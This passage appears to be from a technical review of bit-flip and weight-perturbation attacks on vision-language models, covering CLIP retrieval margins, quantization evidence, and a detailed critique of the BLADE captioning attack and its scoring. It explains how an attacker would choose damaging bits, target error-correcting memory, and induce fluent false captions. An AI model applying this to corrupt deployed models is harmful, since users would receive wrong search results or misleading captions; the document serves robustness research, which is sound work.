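They also examined a common type of error-correcting memory, which stores check bits with each memory word so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. FlipLLM's flips fell in different words, so the memory could repair each one. With this protection, Llama kept 69.8% accuracy, DeepSeek-V2 71.2% and GPT-2 Large 30.4%, each within 0.1 percentage points of the undamaged model. The comparison did not include LLaVA. The memory should also repair LLaVA's seven flips if they are in separate words, but an attacker who knew about the protection could look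 for bits that share a word. Rakin and colleagues had already cited research in which memory attacks got past error correction.

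## What weight changes do to image-text retrieval

A search system built on a contrastive model turns a query into a vector and ranks every item in the collection by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. A damaged weight changes the results only if it moves these vectors enough to reorder two items, so its effect depends on how close the items' scores were beforehand.

### How a changed weight reorders results

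In a linear layer, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Changing one weight by Δw changes the output by xΔw, where x is the input that the weight multiplies, so the same bit flip changes the output more when the input is large. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) found that in representative severe failures of OPT-125M, a small text-only model, the harmful flips were in weights that multiply one input channel. That channel's value reached about 6, while the surrounding channels typically stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. In one set of 100 random-fault trials, most left the model close to normal, but five raised its perplexity above 100, one of them to 6,442. If CLIP has similar weak points, an average over random faults would hide them.

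The error passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector. Let v be the vector of a text query, u₁ the vector of the correct image and u₂ that of the best wrong image. The retrieval margin is m = v · (u₁ − u₂). If a fault in the text encoder moves v by δ, the margin becomes

$$m'=m+\delta\cdot(u_1-u_2)$$

The wrong image ranks above the correct one when m′ is negative. The shortest δ that can reverse the order points from u₁ to u₂ and has length m / ‖u₁ − u₂‖.

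Suppose the correct image scores 0.31 and the best wrong one 0.28, a margin of 0.03. If the two image vectors have a cosine of 0.8, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.632 apart. For the wrong image to draw level, the text vector must move by at least 0.03 / 0.632 = 0.047, a turn of about 2.7 degrees. With the same margin and a cosine of 0.95, the images would be only 0.316 apart and the text vector would have to turn by 5.4 degrees, because moving it affects the scores of two similar images similarly.

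An accidental shift is unlikely to point in such a damaging direction. The vectors of CLIP ViT-B/32 have 512 dimensions, and a random step in 512 dimensions typically moves only about 4.4% of its length along any given line. To close the gap in the example, a random step would need to be about 1.07 long, which is longer than the text vector. But a real search involves thousands of wrong images, and the step only has to make one of them outrank the correct image.

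A fault in the image encoder moves both image vectors. In the example, the text vector is 71.9 degrees from the correct image vector and 73.7 degrees from the wrong one. If the correct image vector turns 0.9 degrees away from the text vector and the wrong one turns 0.9 degrees towards it, both will be 72.8 degrees from it.

A rule in Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, covers both cases. If no score changes by more than ε, the top result stays first as long as it leads by at least 2ε, since at worst it falls by ε while a rival rises by ε. In the example, the correct image stays first if no score changes by more than 0.015. Zhou and colleagues applied the rule to rounding errors, but it holds for score changes from any cause.

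### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

A weight change can move vectors a long way without changing any result. If it rotated the outputs of both encoders in the same way, every score would stay the same, because (Ru) · (Rv) = u · v for any rotation R. The distance a vector moves is therefore not enough to measure damage. CLIP's two encoders have separate weights, so a single bit flip is very unlikely to rotate both outputs in the same way, but an attack that changes many weights could come close to doing so.

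The rotations cancel only if the damaged model computes both vectors. Search systems usually compute image vectors once, store them in an index and encode queries as they arrive. If the fault occurs after indexing, the system compares old image vectors with new query vectors. The score becomes u · (Rv), which generally differs from u · v, so an otherwise harmless change can disrupt the search. A fault in the image encoder leaves text searches over the existing index unaffected and damages only the vectors of images added later.

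Zhou and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by rounding the weights of the query encoder to 4 bits and leaving the index at full precision. Rounding both of CLIP's encoders changed the top result for 47.0% of queries on ViT-B/32 and 24.6% on the larger ViT-L/14. Rounding only the query encoder changed it for 27.1% and 15.3%.

The mismatch often did more harm when a single image network encoded both the query and the collection. On all five datasets, rounding only the query side of ViT-L/16, a network trained for classification, changed more top results than rounding both sides. One likely reason is that using the same rounded weights on both sides produces similar errors, some of which cancel. CLIP's encoders have less in common, so fewer of their errors cancel.

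The same fault can also affect the two search directions differently. Suppose it adds a constant vector b to every image vector, as a corrupted bias term near the output could. For a text query v, every image's score changes by v · b, so their order stays the same. For an image query, the score of text j changes by b · v_j, which differs from text to text. Captions whose vectors point in the direction of b score higher for every image query, and a few may start to appear for unrelated images.

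This protection for text queries holds only before renormalization. CLIP divides each image vector by its length after the offset is added, and the offset can lengthen some vectors more than others. In the example, if v · b = 0.10, the scores rise from 0.31 and 0.28 to 0.41 and 0.38. If the image vectors now have lengths 1.10 and 1.00, dividing by them gives 0.373 and 0.380, so the wrong image ranks first.

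### What an attacker would maximize

The natural attack on retrieval is CLIP's training run in reverse. The attacker takes a batch of matching images and texts, and looks for the permitted weight change that makes the contrastive loss L as large as possible:

$$\max_{w'}\;L(w')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w'-w\|_\infty\le r\quad\text{or}\quad d_H(w',w)\le B$$

w is the original weights and w′ the damaged weights. r is the norm bound, B is the bit budget, and d_H is the number of stored bits that differ. The first-order estimate of the damage from a single bit flip still applies, with the contrastive loss in place of a classifier's loss.

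Raising this loss lowers the scores of matching pairs relative to those of mismatched pairs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, do this by altering images and texts rather than weights. They argue that an attack should pull an input towards a wrong match as well as push it away from the right one. The same applies to weight changes, because lowering every score equally leaves the ranking intact.

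The contrastive loss is only an approximate measure of retrieval quality. When CLIP's multiplier 1/τ is at its maximum of 100, a query whose match falls narrowly behind one rival adds about 0.7 to the total loss, while a query whose match falls to a cosine of −1 as a rival rises to +1 adds about 200. An attacker could therefore raise the average loss by severely degrading a few queries and leave Recall@K almost unchanged. Limiting each query's contribution or counting the queries whose margin has become negative would solve this.

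A small random batch contains few images that are easily mistaken for the correct one, whereas a search over thousands of images includes many. An attacker who wants to damage search results would therefore do better to fill the batch with images that are hard to tell apart.

### Direct tests

No published study appears to have run this attack on CLIP, SigLIP, BLIP or ALBEF (which encodes image and text separately before combining them in a third network) and reported Recall@K on Flickr30K or COCO. Studies of random faults have not supplied these results either. It is therefore unknown how much a chosen set of bit flips would damage image-text retrieval.

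The experiment closest to this question is in Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*. To train an error detector for CLIP, they flipped one random bit in its parameters, ran the model again and recorded its class scores. They used two versions of CLIP, with 102 million and 427 million parameters, and three image classification datasets.

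CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest, so the task is a small version of image-to-text retrieval. It is much easier than a caption search, which has to separate thousands of sentences that may describe similar scenes. Reviriego and colleagues used only 10 or 100 classes, with names such as "cat" and "truck". They also assumed that the computer reloads the parameters for each run, so a fault affects only one run. In a search system, such a fault could spoil one query without corrupting the stored index.

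Backdoored versions of CLIP exist and can affect retrieval, but their makers use a much more powerful method than small weight changes. *BadCLIP++* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process, poisons the training pairs and may update the weights without restriction. This shows what a malicious publisher could do, but not how much damage a few bit flips or small weight changes can cause.

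### Indirect evidence from quantized models

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model, and researchers have measured its effect on retrieval. These measurements are indirect evidence about adversarial perturbation, because nobody chose the weight changes to do harm. The same would be true of measurements of pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller.

The most useful data come from the Zhou study, which changed the weights and left the activations (the numbers passed between layers) at full precision. It used OpenAI's CLIP in two sizes and rounded every linear layer of both encoders to 4 or 3 bits, with 128 weights sharing a scale. The queries were 2,000 Flickr30K captions, each with one correct image among 4,000. That is a larger collection than the usual test with 1,000 images, so the scores are not comparable with the Flickr30K results in the original CLIP and BLIP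 papers. These are the results for plain rounding to the nearest value:

| Model and weight size | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after | Top result changed | Correct top result lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 4 bits | 50.1% | 41.9% | 47.0% | 28.4% |
| ViT-B/32, 3 bits | 50.1% | 9.4% | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 4 bits | 59.8% | 59.1% | 24.6% | 10.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 3 bits | 59.8% | 40.1% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

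The last column covers only queries that the original model answered correctly. The larger model withstood rounding better at both sizes, but comparing two models can't establish that model size was the reason.

Few queries had a margin large enough to guarantee that the top result would stay the same. In the 4-bit models, the first image led by at least 2ε for 1.1% of queries on ViT-L/14 and for none on ViT-B/32. Yet 75% of ViT-L/14's top results did not change. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which errors lower the first image's score and raise a rival's as much as possible. Rounding errors rarely do this, but an attacker would try to cause it, so the share of results unchanged by rounding may be a poor guide to how many would stay the same under attack.

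The gaps were narrow. On the 4-bit ViT-L/14, only about 16% of queries had a lead of 0.045 or more over the second image, and on ViT-B/32, 1.5% had a lead of 0.057 or more, so the invented example's margin of 0.03 is plausible. Zhou and colleagues attribute small gaps to the way retrieval models learn. A retrieval model compares each match only with the mismatches in its batch, whereas a classifier learns to separate the correct class from every other class.

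When the top-ranked image changed, the previous runner-up replaced it in 49% of cases on ViT-L/14 and 33% on ViT-B/32. In the other cases, the new top image came from further down the list. Looking only at the top two images, as the worked example does, therefore misses many of the ways a search can go wrong.

When the collection grew from 500 to 4,000 images, the share of queries whose top result changed stayed at about 47% on ViT-B/32 and fell from 34.2% to 24.6% on ViT-L/14. The smaller collection lacked the correct image for 87% of queries, so most searches of it ranked only wrong images, which differed little in how well they matched the query. On the full collection, the top result on ViT-L/14 changed for 10.9% of the queries it had answered correctly and 45.1% of those it had answered wrongly.

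### Direction matters more than size

The experiments with other rounding methods come closest to showing what a deliberate weight change could do. Plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest permitted value. AdaRound uses the same permitted values, but learns whether to round each weight up or down so that the layer's output stays close to the original. It therefore moves each weight at least as far as plain rounding does, and often farther. Even so, AdaRound gave the 3-bit ViT-B/32 a Recall@1 of 37.5%, compared with 9.4% for plain rounding. For the 3-bit ViT-L/14, the figures were 55.0% and 40.1%.

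AdaRound moved the weights further in total than plain rounding but did much less damage, because it chose the directions of the changes well. An attacker would use the same freedom to choose harmful directions. How much more damage this would do than plain rounding is an open question, but a limit on the size of weight changes does not determine the retrieval score.

The effect also depends on which layers change. Zhou and colleagues rounded one CLIP layer at a time to 3 bits and measured how much this changed the gap between the top two images for a typical query. They then stored the most sensitive layers in 4 bits and the others in 3, for an average of 3.5 bits per weight. This recovered 74.3% of the Recall@1 lost by going from 4 bits to 3, averaged over the two models. Choosing the 4-bit layers by how much rounding changed their outputs instead recovered 47.3%. An attacker could use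 the same measurements to decide where to search for damaging bits.

BLIP might be less sensitive to small ranking changes because it uses cosine scores only to select a shortlist, which a matching network then reranks. A correct image that drops from first to tenth place is still on a shortlist of 128, and the matching network can return it to first place if the network's weights are intact. The closest evidence on reranking comes from text search. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the reranker to 4 bits and kept the shortlist fixed, the top document changed for 5% to 10% of queries. At 3 bits, it changed for 12% to 27%. These results are a reason to test BLIP, but they don't predict how it would perform because the reranker was a small text model.

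### Other quantized contrastive models

Most other retrieval figures for quantized models involve more than a weight change. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, on COCO with both weights and activations in 8 bits. With a simple quantization method, Recall@1 for image-to-text retrieval fell from 61.0% to 37.3% for OpenCLIP and from 71.6% to 14.3% for SigLIP2. For text-to-image retrieval, it fell from 41.4% to 26.3% for OpenCLIP and from 52.3% to 13.9% for SigLIP2.

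This may be due to the activations rather than to SigLIP2's weights being more fragile. PTQ4ViT, a more careful quantization method, used the same number of bits and brought image-to-text Recall@1 back to 59.6% for OpenCLIP and 69.7% for SigLIP2. At 6 bits SigLIP2 again did worse, scoring 29.9% against OpenCLIP's 50.6%, and at 4 bits both fell to 0.04%. None of these figures isolates the effect of changing the weights.

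*PTQ4SAM3* (2026) also reports that careful calibration restores retrieval accuracy on Flickr30K and COCO, in this case for a CLIP model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Calibration uses sample data to choose the rounding settings, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

*TernaryCLIP* (2025) goes furthest in reducing precision. Each weight takes one of three values, which requires about 1.58 bits, yet average Recall@5 on Flickr8k, Flickr30K and COCO was only 2.17% below that of a similar model trained without this restriction. This shows that a CLIP model can work with very coarse weights, but TernaryCLIP was trained with the restriction in place and with guidance from a larger model. An ordinary CLIP model might not work as well if its weights were reduced to three values after training.

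### Why Recall@1 can miss damage

On ViT-L/14, 4-bit rounding lowered Recall@1 by less than one percentage point but changed the top image for 24.6% of the 2,000 queries. About 130 queries went from a correct image to a wrong one, about 114 went from a wrong image to the correct one, and about 250 went from one wrong image to another. The change in Recall@1 reflects only the difference between the first two groups, so it doesn't show most of these changes.

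Whether these changes count as damage depends on the user. Someone who can no longer find a photograph is worse off, even if another user has gained. Swapping one wrong image for another may matter little. Losses and gains nearly balance here because rounding pushes scores in directions unrelated to which image is correct. An attacker would instead try to produce the losses without the gains. With only the losses, ViT-L/14's Recall@1 would have fallen to about 53%.

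Recall@1 also ignores everything below first place. If a correct image falls from second place to five-hundredth, the score stays the same, although a person scrolling through the results would notice. The set of top five images stayed the same for only 11.7% of queries on the 4-bit ViT-L/14 and 2.5% on ViT-B/32. Wang and colleagues similarly concluded that the loss of accuracy did not fully describe the effects of single bit flips in the models they studied.

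Comparing the rankings before and after the change avoids this problem. If A_k is the original set of top k results and B_k the new one, then

$$\text{overlap@}k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

If seven of the original top ten results remain in the top ten, overlap@10 is 0.7. The measure does not depend on order within the set, so swapping the first and second results lowers overlap@1 to 0 but leaves overlap@10 at 1.

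Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, averages the overlap over all depths and gives more weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall as k increases. It can be read as the probability that a user who has viewed one result continues to the next, so the average number of results viewed is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. Identical rankings score 1. If only the first two results swap places, the overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at every other depth, so RBO equals p.

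The choice of p therefore affects how serious a change appears. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, which compared rankings after rewording the queries, used p = 0.99. At that setting, swapping the top two results lowers RBO by only 0.01. A smaller p suits a search page where users look mainly at the first few images. The formula printed in that paper contains an extra division that would give identical rankings a score of about 0.05, so anyone reusing the measure should use the standard formula.

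Overlap and RBO need no labels, so they are easy to compute on a deployed system's own queries, but they can't distinguish harm from improvement. When Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, another rounding method, on the 4-bit ViT-L/14, 16.0% of the top results changed while Recall@1 rose from 59.8% to 60.5%. A test of adversarial weight changes would need a label-free measure such as overlap or RBO, a labeled measure such as Recall@1, and the share of correct results lost.

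## What weight changes do to captions

A captioning model builds its answer one token at a time from its whole vocabulary, so a damaged weight can lead it to produce a different sentence or text that isn't a sentence. A search system picks from a fixed collection, so at worst a damaged weight makes it return the wrong item.

### How an error spreads through a caption

At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Since each prediction depends on the earlier words and the image, as *VisMoDAl* (2025) notes for BLIP-2, the probability of a caption t₁, …, t_N for image I is a product:

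$$P(t_1,\dots,t_N\mid I)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},I)$$

If the model always picks the most likely token, a weight change alters the caption only when it makes a different token the most likely at some step. Suppose that after "a man riding a", the logit is 6.0 for "horse" and 5.2 for "cow". The model still outputs "horse" unless the weight change shifts the difference between these logits by more than 0.8 in favour of "cow". This 0.8 gap is much like the margin in retrieval.

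Once the model has written "cow", that word becomes part of the input for every later step. Even an undamaged decoder would then continue differently, perhaps with "in a field" instead of "on a beach". The damaged weight also continues to affect the calculation at each step. Many captioners use beam search, which keeps several partial captions and finally picks the one with the highest total probability. Beam search can recover from a bad choice at one step, but small changes at several steps can add up and change which caption it picks.

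The best measurements of this process come from text-only models. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three such models. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, recovered less often from errors in early steps than in later ones. On one mathematics problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Faults at most of these steps almost never changed the answer, but faults at two of them lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as numbers. The equivalent in a caption would probably be the main noun.

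Huang and colleagues also compared faults in weights with faults in single calculations. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults. A calculation fault while the model was reading the prompt lowered this to 40.2%, and a weight fault to 38.2%. They explain that a calculation fault affects one pass through the network, whereas a corrupted weight stays in use for the whole answer.

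Weight changes may harm captions partly because the model must fix each word before generating the next. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which refine their text over several rounds and fix tokens later. The diffusion models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise, which the paper attributes to fixing tokens later. BLIP and BLIP-2 lack this advantage, but their captions are short, so an error can affect fewer words.

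### Unchanged, nonsensical or false

A weight change may leave a caption exactly the same, because the highest-scoring token at each step has not changed. It may also reword the caption but keep it true, for instance from "a man riding a horse" to "a man on a horse", and an experiment should not count that as damage. In other cases, the caption becomes visible nonsense, such as one word repeated to the end, or a fluent but false sentence, such as "a man riding a cow" for a photograph of a horse. The fluent but false caption is the hardest to notice, since a reader has to look at the image to spot the error.

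The severity of the weight changes seems to affect how the output fails. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of text-only models and sorted the bad answers into four types: broken tokens, drift between languages, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stopped too early. Faulty logic was the most common type at low error rates and broken tokens at high ones. On programming problems the change was abrupt, and all the corrupted answers consisted of broken tokens above one flipped bit in a billion, or about 112 flips in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

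The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates. At one flip in a trillion, the same model would usually have no flipped bits, so some of the fluent errors may have been its ordinary mistakes. Captioning models also make mistakes when undamaged. *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, mentioned something absent from the image in 38.2% of its responses, and LLaVA 7B in 36.4%. To show that a fault caused a false caption, the experimenter therefore also needs the intact model's caption for the same image.

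An attacker can aim directly for text that is fluent but false. *SilentStriker* suppresses the key tokens of correct answers, because attacks that only maximize perplexity make the text unnatural. *TFL* steers a model towards false answers that the attacker has chosen, with little effect on its other answers. Both work on text-only models. BLADE, which Haider and colleagues built in December 2025, is the main attempt at a similar attack on captions. It rewards any drift in meaning, so the attacker does not choose what the false caption says.

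### How BLADE chooses flips

BLADE starts from one image I and one human caption for it, y*. It looks for bit flips that make the model's caption c score highly on

$$J(c)=\bigl[1-\cos(\phi(y^*),\phi(c))\bigr]-\lambda\log \mathrm{PPL}(c)$$

φ turns a sentence into a vector using Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The bracketed term measures how far apart the human caption and the model's caption are in meaning. PPL is the perplexity of the model's caption according to DistilGPT2, a small language model. λ, which Haider and colleagues set to 0.005, controls how heavily awkward text counts against the caption.

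The search can't differentiate J because choosing words is a discrete step. Instead, it uses the usual language-model loss on the model's current caption. Raising this loss makes that caption less likely. BLADE computes the gradient for each weight, keeps the 5,000 weights with the largest gradients and scores every bit in them by |gΔw|, the absolute value of the first-order estimate of the change in loss. Because the score ignores sign, flips expected to make the current caption more likely can also rank highly. These flips are a poor way to change the caption, so a later step has to remove them.

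BLADE tests the 100 best candidates by temporarily applying them singly or in small bundles and generating a new caption each time. It keeps the flips that raise J, applies them together, produces three captions by beam search and selects the one with the highest J. If this caption scores higher than the best so far, BLADE leaves the flips in place; otherwise it reverses them. The process runs for at most ten rounds per image and stops early once the distance from the human caption is at least 0.4 and the perplexity is at most 300.

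With λ = 0.005, the perplexity term has very little influence. Suppose the original caption has a distance of 0.20 and a perplexity of 60, which gives a J of about 0.18. A fluent false caption with a distance of 0.35 and a perplexity of 80 scores 0.33. Gibberish with a distance of 0.90 and a perplexity of 5,000 scores 0.86, the highest of the three. At λ = 0.5, the gibberish would score lowest.

Even so, the choice of λ made little difference when Haider and colleagues tried seven values from 0.0001 to 0.5 on BLIP-base. The judge's syntax ratings stayed between 95 and 97 out of 100, and the composite success scores between 14.7 and 17.4. Something other than the perplexity term must be keeping the captions fluent. At λ = 0.5, a sixfold cut in perplexity adds 0.9 to J, which is more than most changes in meaning could add. If such a different objective produces almost the same results, the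 objective may have little influence on the search.

The choice of layers is a more likely explanation for the fluency. The main experiments flipped bits only in the last two cross-attention layers. Haider and colleagues describe the target as the language model, but BLIP-2's cross-attention is in the Q-Former, so the flips were presumably there. The intact language model would then be generating normal English from slightly wrong image features.

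### The experiment

Haider and colleagues tested BLIP-base, which has 223 million parameters, and the BLIP-2 versions built on OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They used 100 images from Flickr8k and 100 from COCO, allowed 1 to 100 flips, and started with an undamaged model for each image. On the largest model, BLADE averaged 321 seconds per image, compared with 242 for progressive bit search, 832 for AttentionBreaker and 6 for random flips.

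The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It saw the image together with the original caption and the new one, and rated several qualities from 0 to 100. A formula then combined these ratings into a composite score, which Haider and colleagues call the attack success rating. These are the average scores on COCO for BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B:

| Method | 1 flip | 5 flips | 20 flips | 100 flips |
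|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 17.4 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Random flips | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Progressive bit search | 15.0 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| AttentionBreaker | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

Across the eleven bit budgets tested, BLADE scored about 17 to 20, random flips 12 to 14, progressive bit search 8 to 15 and AttentionBreaker 4 to 6. On Flickr8k with the OPT-2.7B version, BLADE again scored highest at every budget, at 15 to 19 against 10 to 11 for random flips.

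The share of captions that stayed exactly the same differed far more between methods. The percentages below are averages over the bit budgets:

| Model | Images | BLADE | Random flips | Progressive bit search | AttentionBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | Flickr8k | 31% | 69% | 10% | 76% |
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | COCO | 18% | 48% | 9% | 76% |
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | Flickr8k | 27% | 53% | 9% | 76% |
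| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | COCO | 35% | 54% | 6% | 73% |
| BLIP-base | Flickr8k | 34% | 43% | 5% | 86% |
| BLIP-base | COCO | 34% | 31% | 3% | 82% |

Of the two older attacks, AttentionBreaker usually leaves the caption unchanged. Progressive bit search nearly always changes it, but often into long or repetitive text. BLADE usually changes the caption and keeps it readable. In one example, "two people sitting on a bench" became "a man sitting on a bench". Another change was barely an error, replacing only "wall" with "ledge".

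Some of the captions BLADE leaves unchanged are not failed attacks. Haider and colleagues note that the search avoids flips when the original caption already meets the attack's target. Even an accurate caption can meet it, because BLADE measures distance from a single human caption, and two people can correctly describe different parts of the same scene.

### What the composite score counts

The score is easy to misread as the percentage of successful attacks. It is an average of

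$$0.5\max(0,F_0-F^*)+0.3M+0.2\,S_b\,\frac{50+R}{100}$$

F₀ and F* are the judge's ratings of how faithful the original and new captions are to the image. M is how misleading the new caption is, S_b is how hard the change is to notice, and R is the harm that believing the new caption could cause.

With typical ratings of 90 for subtlety and 16 for risk, an attack that changes only a caption's wording and leaves it accurate still scores about 12 points. The first two terms contribute nothing, because faithfulness does not fall and M is 0, but the last term is 0.2 × 90 × 0.66. If the caption becomes more accurate, the first term is zero and the subtlety points remain. The formula can therefore give credit to an attack that does not move the caption away from the truth, contrary to what Haider and colleagues say.

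For comparison, a subtle edit that lowers faithfulness from 90 to 60 and has a misleadingness rating of 40 would score 15 + 12 + 12, or 39. An average of 18 could come from a minority of seriously false captions or from many trivial edits. The share of captions that were both fluent and false would be more useful, but Haider and colleagues do not report it.

The separate ratings suggest that most captions on COCO were still fairly accurate after BLADE. Averaged over the bit budgets, the OPT-6.7B version's captions rated 83.2 for faithfulness and 15.0 for misleadingness after BLADE, compared with 84.2 and 13.5 after random flips. The faithfulness gap was wider on Flickr8k with OPT-2.7B, where the averages were 77.6 after BLADE and 81.7 after random flips.

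Regardless of the formula, a caption scores zero if it keeps too little of the original's form (a structure rating below 50), if its syntax rating is below 70, or if the judge marks it as ungrammatical, meaningless or self-contradictory. The structure rule also excludes captions that are fluent but false. For example, "a dog running along a beach" would be a serious error for a photograph of two people on a bench, but it would probably score zero because it keeps so little of the original caption.

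The judge's syntax ratings also distinguish poorly between nonsense and fluent text. Haider and colleagues rescored the OPT-6.7B attacks on Flickr8k with other judges. GPT-4o-mini rated the syntax of progressive bit search's captions at 90 to 94, while GPT-4.1-mini gave them 45 to 86 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31 to 63. All three rated BLADE's captions above 95. The evidence that BLADE preserves fluency is therefore fairly strong, and it depends less on the choice of judge than the evidence that its captions mislead.

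### BLADE against random flips

Identical captions normally score zero, so a method can raise its average simply by changing more of them. Dividing the average score by the share of captions that changed gives a rough score per changed caption:

| Model and images | BLADE, all captions | Random, all captions | BLADE, changed captions | Random, changed captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, COCO | 18.4 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
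| OPT-6.7B, Flickr8k | 15.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| OPT-2.7B, Flickr8k | 17.1 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 16.0 | 11.9 | 24.1 | 20.9 |

BLADE leads in every row of the ordinary scores, but this advantage mostly disappears when only changed captions are compared, and random flips do slightly better on the largest model. BLADE's lead may therefore come mainly from changing captions more often, not from making each changed caption more misleading.

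This calculation is limited because the two methods changed captions for different images, and the images that only BLADE affected may have been harder to attack. The average for changed captions also includes those that the rules reduced to zero. Another exception raises the average. If the original caption's faithfulness, F₀, is below 40 and the edit involves at most one token, the score is at least 100 − F₀, which is more than 60. Five such captions among 100 would add at least three points to the average. Haider and colleagues do not say whether this exception overrides the zero for an identical caption.

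The result also depends on which model scores the captions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring the OPT-6.7B captions on Flickr8k, the same division gives 24.9 for BLADE and 13.8 for random flips. With GPT-4.1-mini, it gives 22.6 and 20.8. Gemini's ratings support the view that BLADE's edits are worse than random ones, while GPT-4o-mini's do not.

More surprisingly, the number of random flips hardly affected the scores. On COCO, one random flip scored 13.2 and 100 scored 13.3. If each flip independently had a 5% chance of changing a caption, one flip would change 5% of captions, 20 would change 64% and 100 would change 99%. The scores should then rise steeply with the number of flips, unless the extra flips produced so many nonsense captions, which score zero, that they cancelled the gain. But the syntax and structure ratings hardly changed either, which suggests this didn't happen.

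The simplest explanation is that something other than the flips changed many of the captions. Rounding the weights to INT8 could have changed them if the original captions came from the unrounded model, although the published algorithm rounds first. Decoding could also have changed them, because BLADE picks whichever of three beam captions has drifted furthest by its own measure, and even with no flips that may not be the caption the model would normally produce. Haider and colleagues do not report a run with zero flips, which would show whether the captions change without them.

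The random baseline also looks unusual next to other studies. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of random flips did no harm to models that control robots from images and instructions, while 1 to 5 chosen flips broke some of them. *Rotated Robustness* tested random faults on OPT-125M, a much smaller relative of BLIP-2's backbone. Each trial flipped 0.03% of the model's INT8 weight bits, or roughly 200,000, and rarely did serious harm. In some of the rare collapses, a single flip reproduced the failure on its own. These studies don't prove that the BLADE baseline is wrong, because they measured task success or perplexity, and a caption's wording can change without affecting either.

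The number of flips also had little effect on BLADE's scores, but the explanation here is simpler. Although Haider and colleagues describe each budget as an exact number of flips, their algorithm reverses unsuccessful flips and can stop early, so an attack with a budget of 100 may use far fewer flips.

### Attacking more layers

Restricting the attack to two layers favored BLADE over progressive bit search. When Haider and colleagues let both methods flip bits anywhere in BLIP-base, progressive bit search scored 29.0 with one flip and 30.8 with two, while BLADE scored 19.7 and 18.8. These scores contradict their statement that BLADE scores highest at every budget.

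Progressive bit search quickly became too destructive with more flips. Its score fell to 12.5 at three flips, 3.9 at four and zero from 40 onwards. The structure rating fell from 70 at one flip to zero at 40, while misleadingness rose from 46 to almost 100. So the older method can produce misleading captions that still resemble the originals, provided it stops after one or two flips. BLADE's advantage is that it remains usable with more flips.

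BLADE scored 17 to 23 when it could attack every linear layer of BLIP-base, compared with about 15 to 17 for the last two cross-attention layers. It also left only 14.5% of captions unchanged. However, the time per image rose from 77 to 465 seconds, and the captions were somewhat less fluent.

The result for attacks on the whole model is uncertain because the supplementary material gives two incompatible sets of figures. One table gives BLADE scores of about 11 to 13, and Haider and colleagues conclude from it that attacking the whole model works less well than attacking the linear layers. But a second table lists those same figures, identical in every rating, as the results for random flips. It gives BLADE scores of about 19 to 22, which would make attacking the whole model roughly as effective as attacking the linear layers.

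They also tried BLADE on GIT-base, a Microsoft captioning model with a different design, and it scored 17 to 22. Without a random baseline for that model, we can't tell whether choosing the flips made any difference.

### One image at a time

BLADE searches for new flips for every image and then restores the model, so its scores describe 100 separate attacks on each test set. A real fault in stored weights stays in place from one image to the next. Flips that change two people to one man in one photograph's caption may leave the next caption unchanged or turn it into nonsense. To get BLADE's result on a live system, an attacker would need to know the image in advance, search for several minutes and change the weights before the model captioned it.

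Text-only models provide some evidence that fixed flips can affect new inputs. *BitHydra* (2025) chose one to four flips using a few prompts and made the damaged model write to its maximum length on prompts that the search had not used. The attack changes how likely the model is to produce the token that ends its answer. This may generalize more easily than a change of meaning, because every answer uses the same ending token while each image needs a different false caption. *BitHydra* did not test multimodal models. Wang and colleagues did examine patterns across many inputs for single fixed flips, but in question answering rather than captioning.

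Testing for persistent damage would mean choosing the flips on one set of images, leaving them in place and captioning a second set. The test would include a run with no flips and separate counts of unchanged, nonsensical, accurate and false captions. Reporting standard caption scores would also make the results easier to compare with other work. Haider and colleagues recorded BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr for each attack, but their results tables omit them.

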